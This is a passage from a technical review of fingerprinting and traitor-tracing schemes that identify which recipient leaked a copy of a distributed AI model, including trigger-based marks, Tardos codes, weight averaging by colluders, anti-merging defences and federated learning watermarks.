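With 20 triggers, three candidates and a threshold of 12 matches, the limit is about 6 per cent, which is too high for a serious accusation. With 100 triggers and a threshold of 60, it is less than one in a million. The distributor can also lower the limit by choosing from more candidates. With ten candidates, the limit for the 20-trigger test is about one in 22,000, and Nasery and colleagues found that benchmark scores stayed flat up to ten candidates. The true risk should be much lower in all these cases, because an unrelated model will rarely prefer the unusual answer.

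A large stock of triggers also helps because a host who recognises a trigger can block it or train the model to answer it differently, and can warn other hosts. Nasery and colleagues therefore recommend assuming, as a worst case, that every trigger becomes public once somebody has used it. *DNF* (2026) generates triggers from a secret rule so that the distributor can more easily replace those that leak.

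### From triggers to a recipient

The simplest way to trace a copy is to give every recipient a separate set of triggers. The distributor then has to try each recipient's set in turn, and colluders can find the triggers easily because no two copies share any. Nasery and colleagues instead give each trigger to each copy with probability *p*, independently of all the others. The distributor can add recipients at any time without looking at earlier copies.

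To trace a service, the distributor tries every trigger. Each time a trigger produces its prearranged answer, every recipient whose copy has that trigger gets one point. The distributor then names the recipient with the most points. This closely resembles the method for pay television, in which subscribers got a mark for each of their keys found in a pirate decoder.

Suppose there are 2,048 triggers and *p* is 0.243. The copy behind the service has about

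2,048 × 0.243 ≈ 498

of them, so its recipient scores 498. Any other recipient has each of those 498 triggers with probability 0.243, and so scores about

2,048 × 0.243² ≈ 121.

(The published formulas have *N*, the number of copies, where *M*, the number of triggers, belongs. The slip makes no difference here because the experiment also had 2,048 copies.)

Innocent scores have a standard deviation of just under 10, so the highest of 2,047 innocent scores would usually be around 155, far below the leaker's 498. If fine-tuning erased 40 per cent of the triggers, the leaker's score would drop to about 299 and the average innocent score to about 73, which are still easy to tell apart.

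Some recipient always has the highest score, so a distributor who followed the rule literally would name somebody even when the service is running an unrelated model. The distributor should therefore compare the top score with what chance would produce. If the service gives *H* prearranged answers, for whatever reason, an innocent recipient's expected score is *Hp*. An unrelated model that matched a third of the triggers by luck would give every recipient about 166 points, so nobody would stand out.

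For a single, undamaged copy, the distributor needs far fewer than 2,048 questions. Any two copies match on a given trigger, both having it or both lacking it, 63 per cent of the time. After 47 triggers, the chance that any innocent recipient fits every reply is about one in a million. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* applies this approach to a small classifier of handwritten digits. The distributor updates the evidence against each recipient after every reply and stops once it is strong enough. With 100 recipients and one leaker, this took 18 queries on average, compared with 600 when every recipient had separate triggers. Clearing an innocent model took 226 or 301 queries, depending on the settings.

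### Coalitions that vote on each answer

Three recipients could run their copies side by side and send every customer's question to all three. Whenever the copies disagree, the question may be a trigger. Nasery and colleagues consider three ways to respond:

- Majority voting gives the answer that most copies produced.
- Minority voting gives the answer that the fewest copies produced.
- Refusal gives no answer unless all the copies agree.

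The marking assumption, applied to answers, is that when all the coalition's copies give the same answer, the coalition gives that answer too. This is more likely to hold for answers than for merged weights, because when the copies agree, the coalition has no sign that anything is unusual.

With 2,048 triggers and *p* = 0.243, all three copies have about 29 triggers in common. Exactly two copies have another 275, only one copy has 856, and none of them has the remaining 888. If copies without a trigger all give the same ordinary answer, the expected results are:

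| Coalition's response | Prearranged answers given | Average colluder's score | Average innocent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 304 | 212 | 74 |
| Minority | 885 | 315 | 215 |
| Refusal | 29 | 29 | 7 |

The colluders score higher than innocent recipients in every case. Minority voting disguises them best, because it reveals so many prearranged answers that innocent recipients also score many points. Refusal reveals the fewest, but the service would refuse 1,130 of 2,048 ordinary-looking questions, which is suspicious in itself. It would also refuse customers' questions whenever the copies differed for some other reason.

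In simulations with 2,048 copies, Nasery and colleagues identified a member of a three-way coalition almost every time when they used more than about 2,048 triggers, or about 500 per copy. This held for all three responses and for a fourth designed to be the hardest to trace.

Larger coalitions are much harder to trace. Nasery and colleagues proved that, for *N* copies, a coalition of up to *K* members and a probability δ of failure, it is enough to have a number of triggers proportional to

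2^*K* × *K*^(*K* + 1) × log(*N*/δ).

As in a Tardos code, extra recipients add little, but the part that depends on the coalition grows extremely fast:

| Coalition size | 2^*K* × *K*^(*K* + 1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 648 |
| 4 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 500,000 |

These are relative sizes, not numbers of triggers, and a proof that a given number of triggers is enough doesn't show that fewer would fail. Colluders can still make tracing harder by refusing to answer whenever their copies disagree, which exposes only the triggers that they all have. With 2,048 triggers and *p* = 0.243, three colluders would expose 29 triggers, four would expose seven, and five would expose fewer than two.

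Raising *p* would give the colluders more triggers in common, but it would help them if they used minority voting. When only one of *K* colluders has a trigger, colluders gain 1/*K* of a point from it on average and innocent recipients gain *p* points, so the innocent recipients gain more if *p* is greater than 1/*K*.

Nasery and colleagues reply that large coalitions are uneconomic, because running *K* copies costs *K* times as much as running one. This argument is reasonable for a company that competes to sell answers, since using five copies would make each answer cost five times as much to produce. It is less convincing for an organisation that wants the model for its own use. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, running five copies would cost two and a half cents per thousand tokens, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a model.

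The reply fails if the colluders average the weights of their copies. They only have to do this once, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, however many copies went into it. They can therefore combine as many copies as they can obtain.

Allocating the triggers with a Tardos code would help against the voters. Some triggers would then be in nearly every copy, so even large coalitions would share many of them, and the code length needed would grow with *K*² instead of the factor in the table. Going from three colluders to four makes a Tardos code less than twice as long but multiplies the factor in the table by 25. The proven code against five colluders among 1,000 recipients has 8,217 positions. If each position is a trigger, a copy has about half of them, or 4,100, well below the 24,576 that Nasery and colleagues fitted into one model. The distributor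 would need a somewhat longer code to allow for triggers lost in fine-tuning, but a Tardos code still looks more promising than relying on the cost of collusion.

### When the host fights back

Fine-tuning on a public dataset is a mild test, because nobody doing it is trying to remove the mark. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten recent schemes, including the one just described, against a host who knows how the scheme works and controls every answer the service gives. The host doesn't know the triggers and has no other model of the same quality.

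For eight of the ten schemes, including the researchers' own, the host could make verification fail on every trigger. The failure rate was 94 per cent for the ninth and 65 per cent for the tenth, which relies on statistical patterns in long answers. In most cases the model stayed nearly as useful to ordinary customers. The experiments used chat models with up to about eight billion weights and at most 128 triggers in each, and they tested proof of ownership, not the tracing rule. More triggers would not obviously help, because a host who can hide 128 prearranged answers can probably hide 500 the same way.

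The weakness is difficult to fix because of how the marks work. Training a model to give one exact answer makes it unusually confident in that answer, and the host can see this confidence. If the distributor trains the trigger more lightly, the confidence falls, but ordinary fine-tuning is then more likely to erase the trigger. Nasery, Contente and colleagues make four recommendations for future schemes:

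1. Triggers should be indistinguishable from real users' questions.
2. Nothing in the model's internal probabilities should give the prearranged answer away.
3. Verification should not depend on the model repeating a memorised answer exactly.
4. Triggers should be independent of one another, and a host should not be able to discover them by questioning the model.

If a host hides every prearranged answer, all recipients score zero, so the distributor can't identify the leaker but won't blame an innocent recipient either. The distributor also can't conclude that a service giving none of these answers is running somebody else's model. Trigger marks are therefore most useful against a host who hasn't thought about them, such as a company that bought the model from a reseller and doesn't know where it came from.

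One newer scheme, *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), addresses part of the problem by keeping some of the mark outside the model, where a thief with the weights can't study it. A trusted registration authority draws a random key and uses it to build an encoder, a small network that scrambles text. The owner fine-tunes the model to turn scrambled text back into the original. In a dispute, a judge scrambles a new passage with the registered encoder, sends it to the suspect service and measures how closely the reply resembles the original. An error-correcting code helps the judge recover replies that the host has altered. Since the judge uses a different passage each time, a thief gains little by training the model to forget a passage revealed in an earlier case.

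The mark passed every check on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights, under more than ten kinds of attack. Some of those attacks cut the success rate of two earlier schemes to zero. This is encouraging, but Xiong and colleagues chose the attacks themselves. The scrambled prompts also don't look like natural language, so a host who filters unusual questions might catch them. Marking lowered Mistral 7B's score on a language-understanding benchmark from 64 to 55 per cent, while the larger LLaMA2 13B lost only one point.

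*EverTracer* tests whether a suspect model has memorised particular texts, rather than whether it gives prearranged answers. The owner first fine-tunes the model on about 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles. The test compares the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text with the probabilities of slightly reworded versions, and adjusts for how a similar model that was not trained on those texts behaves. On unaltered models, it recognised 97 to 100 per cent of the texts, with a false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent per text. The queries look like normal text, with perplexities as low as 22. However, the test requires the service to return probabilities as well as answers, and a host that wants to avoid detection can withhold them.

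*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes SIMPRINT, a scheme that spreads the owner's signature over a pattern of meanings across many replies, so that verification doesn't depend on a few exact answers. The signature stayed readable after fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and merging, and after the questions were reworded. SIMPRINT follows the third recommendation more closely than a list of secret words does.

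SIMPRINT and iSeal prove ownership, and a distributor would have to adapt them to identify a recipient. The obvious way to adapt iSeal is to register a separate key for each recipient. A judge might then have to try all 1,000 keys to trace a leak among 1,000 recipients, and three colluders could defeat the test by majority voting, since each key would work on only one of their copies. Assigning each key to a random subset of recipients, as Nasery and colleagues do with triggers, would address both problems. But each copy would then have to learn to unscramble text from many encoders, perhaps hundreds, and Xiong and colleagues' method trains a model on only one encoder.

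## Testing what happens when recipients average or merge their copies

Colluders can merge their copies into one file, usually by averaging the weights, so they only have to run one model. Before issuing any marked copies, a distributor can merge some itself to check whether the resulting model works and whether its mark can still be traced to at least one of the copies used.

### Why the average of two copies works

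Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense, because hidden unit 17 in one has nothing to do with hidden unit 17 in the other. Copies from the same distributor, however, share an origin. If the original weights are *W*, the hospital's copy is *W* + *h* and the laboratory's is *W* + *l*, where *h* and *l* are the small changes that carry the marks. Their average is

*W* + (*h* + *l*)/2.

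Averaging two copies leaves the original weights intact. If the two marks are unrelated and about the same size, their average is 1/√2 as large as either one, or about 71 per cent. The averaged file is therefore closer to the unmarked model than either copy was. With *c* copies, the averaged mark is 1/√*c* the size of a single mark.

This agrees with tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues averaged pairs of copies under five marking methods. They measured image quality with FID, a statistical comparison of generated images with real ones, in which lower scores are better. The unmarked model scored 23.3. With their own method, before they added a defence against averaging, a single marked copy scored 24.0 and the average of two copies scored slightly better, at 23.6. Averaging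 also improved the scores for two of the other methods. The score for AquaLoRA worsened most, from 24.9 to 27.8.

Averaging is also quick. A computer that reads and writes a gigabyte per second could average two 70-billion-weight models, each 140 gigabytes, in about seven minutes.

### What averaging does to a four-bit mark

Suppose the distributor used projection embedding, which reads a positive total as 1 and a negative total as 0. The hospital's codeword is 0110 and the laboratory's is 1010. Because the reading consists only of multiplication and addition, the total for the averaged file is the average of the two totals:

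| Bit | Hospital's total | Laboratory's total | Averaged file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | +0.9 | −0.10 |
| 2 | +0.9 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| 3 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.05 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.05 |

The third and fourth bits, on which the copies agree, are as clear as before. The first two have almost cancelled out. A program that uses only the signs will output 0010, which is neither recipient's codeword.

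The distributor should therefore keep the totals, because a total near zero is itself evidence that somebody pooled copies that differed there. If the software firm's codeword is 0011, the three possible pairs leave different patterns, where "?" is a total near zero:

- hospital and laboratory: ? ? 1 0
- hospital and firm: 0 ? 1 ?
- laboratory and firm: ? 0 1 ?

When two recipients average their copies, the distributor can tell which pair colluded. Boneh and Shaw proved that no code can guarantee this if colluders can choose either symbol wherever their copies differ, but recipients who average their copies don't make that choice.

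They also give it up if they build the new file by taking each weight at random from one copy or the other. Each bit of a projected mark is spread over all the chosen weights, so taking a random half of them from each copy gives roughly the same totals as averaging.

An uneven average is easier to trace to the recipient whose copy makes up more of it, and harder to trace to the other. With 70 per cent of the hospital's copy and 30 per cent of the laboratory's, the first two totals become −0.50 and +0.33. The signs now give 0110, the hospital's codeword.

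Some marks for image generators are read from the pictures, so the distributor gets a bit rather than an exact total. *The Stable Signature* (2023), which hides a 48-bit mark in every generated image, found that averaging two copies preserved the bits on which they agreed and randomized the others. *AquaLoRA* (2024) measured the same effect: the average reading was 0.04 where both copies held 0, 0.97 where both held 1, and about 0.5 where they differed.

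Two random codewords agree on half their bits, and a random reading is right half the time, so each of two colluders should match about 75 per cent of the recovered mark. For larger coalitions, a simple guess is that each bit goes to the majority, with ties broken at random. That guess fits what Fei and colleagues measured with four marking methods:

| Copies averaged | Match predicted by majority vote | Average match measured |
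|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75–77% |
| 3 | 75% | 72–77% |
| 5 | 69% | 67–71% |
| 10 | 62% | 61–64% |
| 20 | 59% | 56–59% |

An innocent recipient matches 50 per cent of the bits on average. With 48 bits, the standard deviation is about seven percentage points, so a member of a 20-copy coalition hardly differs from an innocent recipient.

### How far averaging obeys the marking assumption

Boneh and Shaw based the marking assumption on the fact that colluders cannot find a mark where their copies agree. *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* (2009) gives another reason to believe it: colluders without the secret key cannot write a symbol that none of them received.

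For a projected mark, averaging alone satisfies the assumption, because the average of two positive totals is positive. With AquaLoRA, 3 or 4 per cent of the bits on which the copies agreed were misread after pooling, which is no worse than the error rate of about 5 per cent in a single copy. But colluders can also alter the weights before or after the merge. Fine-tuning can push a total across zero, and reordering the weights can scramble every bit.

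The same paper assumes that colluders treat every position independently and by the same rule. That is reasonable when they average their copies, but not when they splice a model from whole layers. If the distributor wrote 40 bits into each layer, colluders who take layers 1 to 16 from the hospital's copy and the rest from the laboratory's take each layer's 40 bits together. Innocent recipients are still protected, but the distributor's estimate of how often it will catch a colluder might be wrong.

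### The codes needed and the space available

A Tardos code for 1,000 recipients needs 1,315 positions to withstand two colluders, 2,959 for three and 8,217 for five. The carriers tested so far hold much less, or only just enough:

| Carrier | Bits |
|---|---|
| Image generator, read from its pictures | 48 |
| Weight rewriting, example for a 32-layer model | 256 |
| Weight rewriting, all three kinds, 7 billion weights | 1,280 |
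| Weight rewriting, all three kinds, 70 billion weights | 3,200 |

Forty-eight bits are too few to reliably identify even two colluders. Each colluder matches about 36 of the bits, and an innocent recipient has a 0.036 per cent chance of matching at least that many. Among 1,000 recipients, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one innocent recipient does so. Fei and colleagues calculate that 48 bits could serve nearly 20 million users with codewords spaced well apart, but that spacing protects against errors in reading the bits, not against recipients pooling their copies.

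Weight rewriting can hold a longer code, but Fernandez and colleagues' marks arrange the same weights differently in each copy, and averaging two arrangements breaks the model. Colluders would have to splice whole blocks or undo the rewriting before averaging. A projected mark is better suited to a code meant to survive averaging, although every copy needs extra training.

### DeepMarks and its codebook

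Chen, Rouhani and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMarks*, were the first to combine a projected mark with a code designed for collusion. Their codebook comes from combinatorial design. Each codeword has *k* zeros, and any two codewords have at most one zero in the same place. With *v* positions there is room for

*v*(*v* − 1) / (*k*(*k* − 1))

users, and the distributor can identify every member of a coalition of up to *k* − 1.

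In their example with seven users, user 6 has 1100110 and user 7 has 1110001. Averaging the two copies gives values of +1, +1, 0, −1, 0, 0 and 0. The distributor counts a value as 1 only if it is above 0.85, so it reads 1100000. This pattern has a 1 exactly where both users have a 1, and no other set of users would produce it.

The main DeepMarks tests used a code with 31 positions for 31 users, which guaranteed tracing of up to five colluders. Chen and colleagues tested two small image classifiers and drew 1,000 random coalitions of each size. For coalitions of up to five, they identified every colluder and accused nobody innocent. They also compared DeepMarks with an older method that gave each user an unrelated mark. Three users averaged their marked layers, which produced a classifier that was 92.14 per cent accurate, slightly better than one marked copy at 92.03 per cent. DeepMarks identified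 the colluders every time, and the older method did so 3.84 per cent of the time.

By the formula above, the codebook for 1,000 users would need about 78 positions against two colluders and about 174 against five, compared with 1,315 and 8,217 for the Tardos code. It is shorter because it assumes that colluders will average their copies, while a Tardos code works however they combine them. If users 6 and 7 found a way to keep a 1 wherever either of them had one, the distributor would read 1110111, which no set of users could produce by averaging.

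Chen and colleagues tested only averaging, and only in the layer that carried the mark. They simulated fine-tuning by adding random noise to the weights, whereas real training moves weights in consistent directions. Their marks survived when they pruned 99 per cent of the weights in the marked layer, but writing a second mark into that layer caused reading errors and sharply reduced detection of small coalitions.

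### Tracing a merged model from its answers

In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González tested the harder case, in which the distributor starts with only the merged model's answers. They trained each of 100 copies of their digit classifier to give its own set of labels to the same 1,000 trigger inputs. They chose the labels with a ten-symbol Tardos code and put a second mark in the weights.

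Averaging copies weakens the mark in the weights by a predictable amount. Each user is assigned one direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, at right angles to every other user's, and training pushes the copy's projected weights towards it. A perfect match scores 1 and an uninvolved user scores about 0. When *c* colluders average their copies equally, the result points equally towards each of their directions, and each colluder scores 1/√*c*. That is 0.71 for two colluders and 0.41 for six. Random scores in 1,000 dimensions are typically around 0.03, so all six can be distinguished from uninvolved users. The method can support only as many users as there are dimensions.

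The answers are much less predictable. A label depends on which of ten outputs is highest after several layers of calculation, and averaging changes all those layers at once. If the hospital's copy labels a trigger "3" and the laboratory's labels it "7", their average may choose a third digit. This table gives the percentage of triggers for which a model gave a label that none of the colluders had, in breach of the marking assumption:

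| Later change | One copy | Two averaged | Six averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.3 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Pruning 80% of weights | 19.0 | 31.7 | 29.0 |

With two colluders, a model that picked one of the ten labels at random would breach the assumption at least 80 per cent of the time, so the pruned averages still carry plenty of information, though the distributor has to ask more questions to collect it. In 2,500 simulated coalitions of six, tested with and without fine-tuning or pruning, the scheme always accused a colluder.

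The kind of trigger matters because all copies have learned the same main task. If the trigger is a normal picture of a 5, the merged model tends to answer "5", whatever the separate copies had learned to output. Random noise patterns worked best, but a host could easily filter them out. Digits with a little noise mixed in were a compromise. Tracing failed unless the copies started from the same initial weights.

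Averaging seemed to act like a majority vote on the labels, and a version of the code tuned to that behaviour needed fewer queries. The image generators showed a similar pattern, but a ten-label classifier is very different from a language model that chooses among thousands of tokens, so breach rates for language models would need to be measured separately.

### Putting triggers in weights that matter

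A copy can answer every trigger correctly but become untraceable when somebody averages it with others. In *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, a later paper, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González found that plain training quickly reached perfect accuracy on the triggers but stored them in a small, weak group of neurons, and that combining copies then disrupted the answers.

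Their remedy was to make the triggers rely on weights that are also important for the main task, since colluders can't change those much without harming the model. They tried two ways to judge importance. One favours large weights and the other favours weights that vary little from copy to copy. Before training the triggers, they scaled down the less important weights. In the first version, each weight is multiplied by

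exp[−2 × (largest size in the layer − its own size)].

A weight whose size is 0.1 below the largest keeps 82 per cent of its value, and one 0.5 below keeps 37 per cent.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González compared both versions with a scheme that already used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the triggers don't depend on a few of them. In tests with one, two, six and ten colluders, both versions generally needed fewer queries to make an accusation. The one based on variation did less well after fine-tuning. The network was again a small digit classifier, and they say it is still an open question whether the approach is practical for complex tasks and larger networks.

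### Making pooled copies useless

A distributor can also try to stop the merged model from working. The small network from earlier outputs 26 for the inputs 1 and 2, and so does its copy with the two hidden units swapped. The average of the two files outputs 30, because it blends two different units in each position. Across thousands of units, errors like this add up to a broken model.

Fei and colleagues apply this to Stable Diffusion's image decoder, the part that turns the model's internal representation into a picture. They insert a small module with 128 channels and write each user's 48-bit mark into it. Then they give every user a secret rearrangement of the module, made of three changes that leave its output the same:

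- a random order for the channels,
- random scaling factors that cancel out later in the module, and
- random sign flips, which also cancel out.

Sign flips are possible because the module only multiplies and adds. They would change the answer in the small network above, because that network replaces negative totals with zero.

Averaging two of these copies worsened FID from 23.6 to 79.5. Even a mixture with 10 per cent of one copy and 90 per cent of the other was visibly damaged. Adding more colluders didn't restore image quality. With 3, 5, 10 and 20 copies, the images' similarity to the reference images was 11 to 13 decibels, compared with about 30 for other marking methods (higher is better). Each of the three changes ruined the images on its own.

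Fei and colleagues also tried three other ways to merge two copies. One took each weight at random from either copy, one took whichever of the two weights was further from zero, and one took the square root of the average squared weight. All three gave similarities of only 5 or 6 decibels. The last test is uninformative, because squaring removes every minus sign and would break almost any network. For the other two, they reported no results on copies without the rearrangements, so the tests don't show how much of the damage the defence caused.

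The earlier paper *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) similarly reported that averaging two users' weights significantly reduced image quality, because the part of the model that controls the watermark received conflicting signals.

### Whether colluders can line the copies up again

The defence fails if colluders can put their copies into the same arrangement before averaging. Fei and colleagues argue that this is infeasible because there are 128! orders for the channels and 2²⁵⁶ patterns of sign flips, which together give more than 10²⁹² combinations.

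That number matters only to someone who guesses a complete arrangement at a time. It's possible instead to match the pieces one by one, as in a jigsaw, and distributors already line up rearranged weights when they read marks. *HDMark* (2026), a marking scheme for a different type of model, lets the verifier work out a secret reordering and its sign flips by comparing the altered encoder with the original.

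Evidence from a related problem supports the same conclusion. Some developers publish fine-tuned models but disguise the weights with similar rearrangements to prevent others from merging the models. *Model Unmerging* (2025) tested one such protection and found that realignment without training data restored only part of the merged model's accuracy. But Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, defeated that protection and several others, restoring accuracy on the protected task to 66.4 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for an unprotected merge.

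Their attackers had the public model from which the protected one was made. Colluders with two copies of a private model lack the original, but they can compare their copies, which differ only in mark and arrangement. Fei and colleagues did not test colluders who realign their copies, so a distributor should assume that skilled colluders can do so.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues also propose a countermeasure: pushing some of the weights away from the public model during fine-tuning. After the same attack, the merged model's accuracy was only 27.4 per cent, while the protected models lost less than one percentage point of their own accuracy. To use this against colluding recipients, the distributor would probably have to train every copy separately, pushing each in a different direction.

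### Tracing a coalition or disabling its product

Disabling the merged model works before any leak. The distributor doesn't have to find the file, read a mark or prove anything, and the size of the coalition makes little difference. The method also needs no long code, so it appeals to people whose marks hold 48 bits.

But the colluders will notice at once that their merged model is broken, and can keep trying until one works. They get no such feedback from tracing. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out that colluders cannot reliably estimate how likely they are to be caught, so tracing still deters them even when it is imperfect. Disabling merged models also does nothing against the coalitions that Nasery and colleagues describe, which run their copies separately and vote on the answers.

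Rearranged copies also inconvenience honest recipients. If two departments of a hospital had separately marked copies, they couldn't merge their fine-tuned versions, and an adapter trained on one copy might not work on the other. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González doubt that the approach applies directly to federated learning, where participants' updates have to be compatible throughout training.

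The distributor can combine the two strategies by writing a long traitor-tracing code into the weights as a projected mark, then giving each copy its own secret arrangement. Colluders who average the files as they are get a useless model. If they realign the copies first, the average works but still contains the pooled code, which the distributor can read after aligning the file with the original.

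### A test plan

A distributor needs to test the merged copies as well as the separate ones, and the tester should know how the scheme works. For a code designed to withstand three colluders, the following settings would cover the main risks:

| What to vary | Settings |
|---|---|
| Copies pooled | 2, 3, 5 and 10, with a single copy for comparison |
| Way of merging | Equal average; uneven average; each weight from a random copy; whole layers from random copies; median or largest value; average after realignment |
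| Later change | None; fine-tuning on real data; 4-bit quantisation; pruning |

The code isn't guaranteed to trace coalitions of five or ten, but the distributor still needs to know whether such coalitions lead to false accusations. Layer splicing is also worth testing because it can preserve marks differently from averaging. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues trained their marks to withstand averaging and found that the marks mostly survived random layer sampling too, but another scheme's marks might not.

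For uneven averages, the tester should report how many copies effectively took part. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026), a study of marked speech recordings, uses the measure

1 / (*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …),

where the *a*s are the members' shares. Two equal shares give 2, while a 90:10 split gives only 1.2 and is nearly a leak by one person. In the same study, colluders who knew the codewords chose their shares to make the mixture resemble the mark of somebody outside the group. The plan therefore needs trials in which the coalition aims at a chosen innocent recipient, as well as trials with random shares.

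Tests should also check which recipients the distributor would name. Guo and colleagues at Lenovo list averaging, cutting and pasting, and taking the maximum or median as ways to collude. The collusion test they describe measures how hard it is for colluders to locate the marks, not whether the distributor can trace the merged model.

For each setting, the report should give:

1. the merged model's performance, next to that of a merge of copies without the defence;
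2. the percentage of coalitions in which the distributor identified at least one member, and the average share of members identified;
3. the percentage in which it accused anybody innocent;
4. how often the recovered symbol was one that no member had; and
5. for marks read from answers, the number of queries.

The first item prevents two misreadings of the results. Failing to trace a merged model doesn't matter if the model is useless, and the defence deserves no credit for a broken model if the same merge would have broken ordinary copies.

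The table has 96 combinations of pooled settings. With 32 random coalitions for each, the distributor would run 3,072 trials. If none of them led to a false accusation, the distributor could be 95 per cent confident that the false-accusation rate was below about one in a thousand across that mix of settings. For any single setting, 32 trials without a false accusation would rule out only rates above about 9 per cent at the same confidence level.

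A quarter of those trials involve fine-tuning, which takes too much compute to repeat 768 times on a very large model. The distributor could run the full plan on a smaller model of the same design and repeat a few dozen cases on the real one. If the rates of reading errors are similar on both models, the distributor can simulate many more coalitions using only the codewords and those rates. If the rates are much higher on the real model, the small-scale results don't apply, and the distributor should lengthen the code or run more full-size tests before issuing any copies.

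## Marking copies when the recipients also train the model

A licensee usually receives a finished model once. In federated learning, the recipients help train the model and get a new version after every round, sometimes more than a thousand times. The distributor therefore has to mark copies repeatedly while the recipients' training changes them.

### One round of federated learning

Suppose the hospital, the laboratory and the software firm want to train a medical model together, but can't share their patients' records. They use a central server, which repeats the same round many times:

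1. The server sends the current model to the participants, known as clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own private data.
3. The clients send their trained copies, or just the changes, back to the server.
4. The server averages them, usually giving more weight to clients with more data. The average is the model for the next round.

A single weight might start at 0.50 and, after training, be 0.56 at the hospital, 0.52 at the laboratory and 0.48 at the firm. If all three have the same amount of data, the new value is the average, 0.52. The records never leave their owners, but every client now has the same model, so a leaked copy could have come from any of them.

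To tell the copies apart, the server might instead send out 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. If the clients make the same changes as before, they return 0.57, 0.51 and 0.48. The average is 0.52 again because the marks cancel out.

### What makes tracing harder

A client can save its copy in any round, so the copies must be marked as soon as the model is worth stealing. In *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024) suggest the cautious rule of protecting the model from the moment it outperforms one that a single client could train alone. In their experiment, a lone client reached about 86 per cent accuracy.

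The server could average the copies and then mark them again in every round. This works for marks in the weights, because a large network has more weights than it needs. Triggers are harder to replace because they change the model's behaviour. According to Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues, adding them again each round often either makes the model lose its ability to do its main task or leaves the triggers too weak to read.

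If the server instead keeps a separate marked copy for each client, the copies become increasingly different. Changes that improve the hospital's copy may then be useless or even harmful to the laboratory's, and they can also carry traces of the hospital's mark into the other clients' copies.

Collusion is easier too. One party can pose as two clients, and a hospital group might enrol two of its hospitals quite openly.

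### Marks in the weights

*FedTracker* uses projection embedding to put a 128-bit recipient mark in each copy, in the weights that rescale signals in the network's batch-normalisation layers. The server writes the mark in every round, stopping each time as soon as the mark is strong enough, to limit the effect on the model.

The investigator has to look at the size of each bit's total, as well as its sign, to read this mark from the leaked weights. In one test with 30 clients, counting matching bits identified the right client for only 23 per cent of copies, while a score based on the size of the totals did so for all of them. That score traced every copy in the paper's tests, which had up to 50 clients and included fine-tuning and attempts to overwrite the mark, but none of the tests pooled copies.

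Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Leaked the Model?*, gave each client its own set of trigger images. To make them, the server hides the client's key in 500 images unrelated to the main task, changing them too slightly for a person to notice. It then temporarily replaces the network's last layer with a secret decoder with at least one output per client. It trains the rest of the network until the images decode to the client's key, then puts the original layer back and sends the client its copy.

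The decoder is necessary because a classifier with ten labels can't assign a different label to each of 100 clients. In a test with 100 clients, the method traced 6 per cent of copies without the decoder and 100 per cent with it. With the decoder, the method also traced every copy in a test with 600 clients, although each copy then recognised only 73 per cent of its triggers.

Reading the mark requires white-box access, although Yu and colleagues say the investigator doesn't need the suspect model's weights. The investigator has to put the decoder inside the model, which isn't possible through a website. For a model behind a website, Yu and colleagues suggest adding an ordinary ownership watermark.

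They didn't test pooled copies. They also started marking only at round 20 or 40, because they considered earlier versions not worth protecting. In the digit-recognition task, the model was 85 per cent accurate before the first marks were added and 89 per cent accurate at the end, so a client could have saved an almost finished model with no mark in it. This gap is easy to close, since starting at round 5 worked just as well in a later test.

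### Triggers that don't survive a merge

The 2024 study by Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González was the first of these to test collusion. It used their earlier scheme for marking both the weights and the answers of a small digit classifier. There were 100 clients, ten of whom trained in each round, and the simulated colluders combined up to six copies by averaging them.

Federated training hardly affected the marks in the weights. The clients' marks are at right angles to one another and the server reads them all with the same secret matrix, so training a copy towards its own mark also removes traces of the others. The investigator could identify all six members of every coalition tested, even after the coalition had pruned 80 per cent of the merged model.

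The copies also learned all 1,000 triggers, but when two clients averaged their copies, the investigator identified neither client in 497 of 500 trials. With six colluders, the investigator failed every time. Even a single leaker escaped identification in 84 per cent of trials by fine-tuning the copy, and in 72 per cent by pruning it.

The clients' own training probably causes this, because it keeps changing the neurons that matter for the main task and so pushes the triggers into the weak neurons that averaging disrupts. When the researchers added dropout, the investigator caught at least one colluder in every trial. With six colluders and heavy pruning, this took 97 queries on average.

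Marking every copy in every round takes a lot of resources, so they also tried marking them less often once the marks were established. This raised the average to 140 queries, still a small part of the 1,000 available. However, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues later found that dropout did not make triggers resistant to collusion in larger networks.

### Keeping the mark out of the average

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Black-Box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, avoid mixing the marks by reserving some weights for them. In their scheme, TraMark, the server chooses the 1 per cent of weights closest to zero, which usually matter least. It averages the other 99 per cent as usual but lets each client's copy keep its own values for the reserved weights:

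new copy = old copy + average change (unreserved weights) + the client's own change (reserved weights).

The server then trains only the reserved weights until the client's copy gives the assigned label to that client's trigger images. To trace a leak, the investigator sends every client's trigger images to the suspect service and finds the set that gets the most assigned labels.

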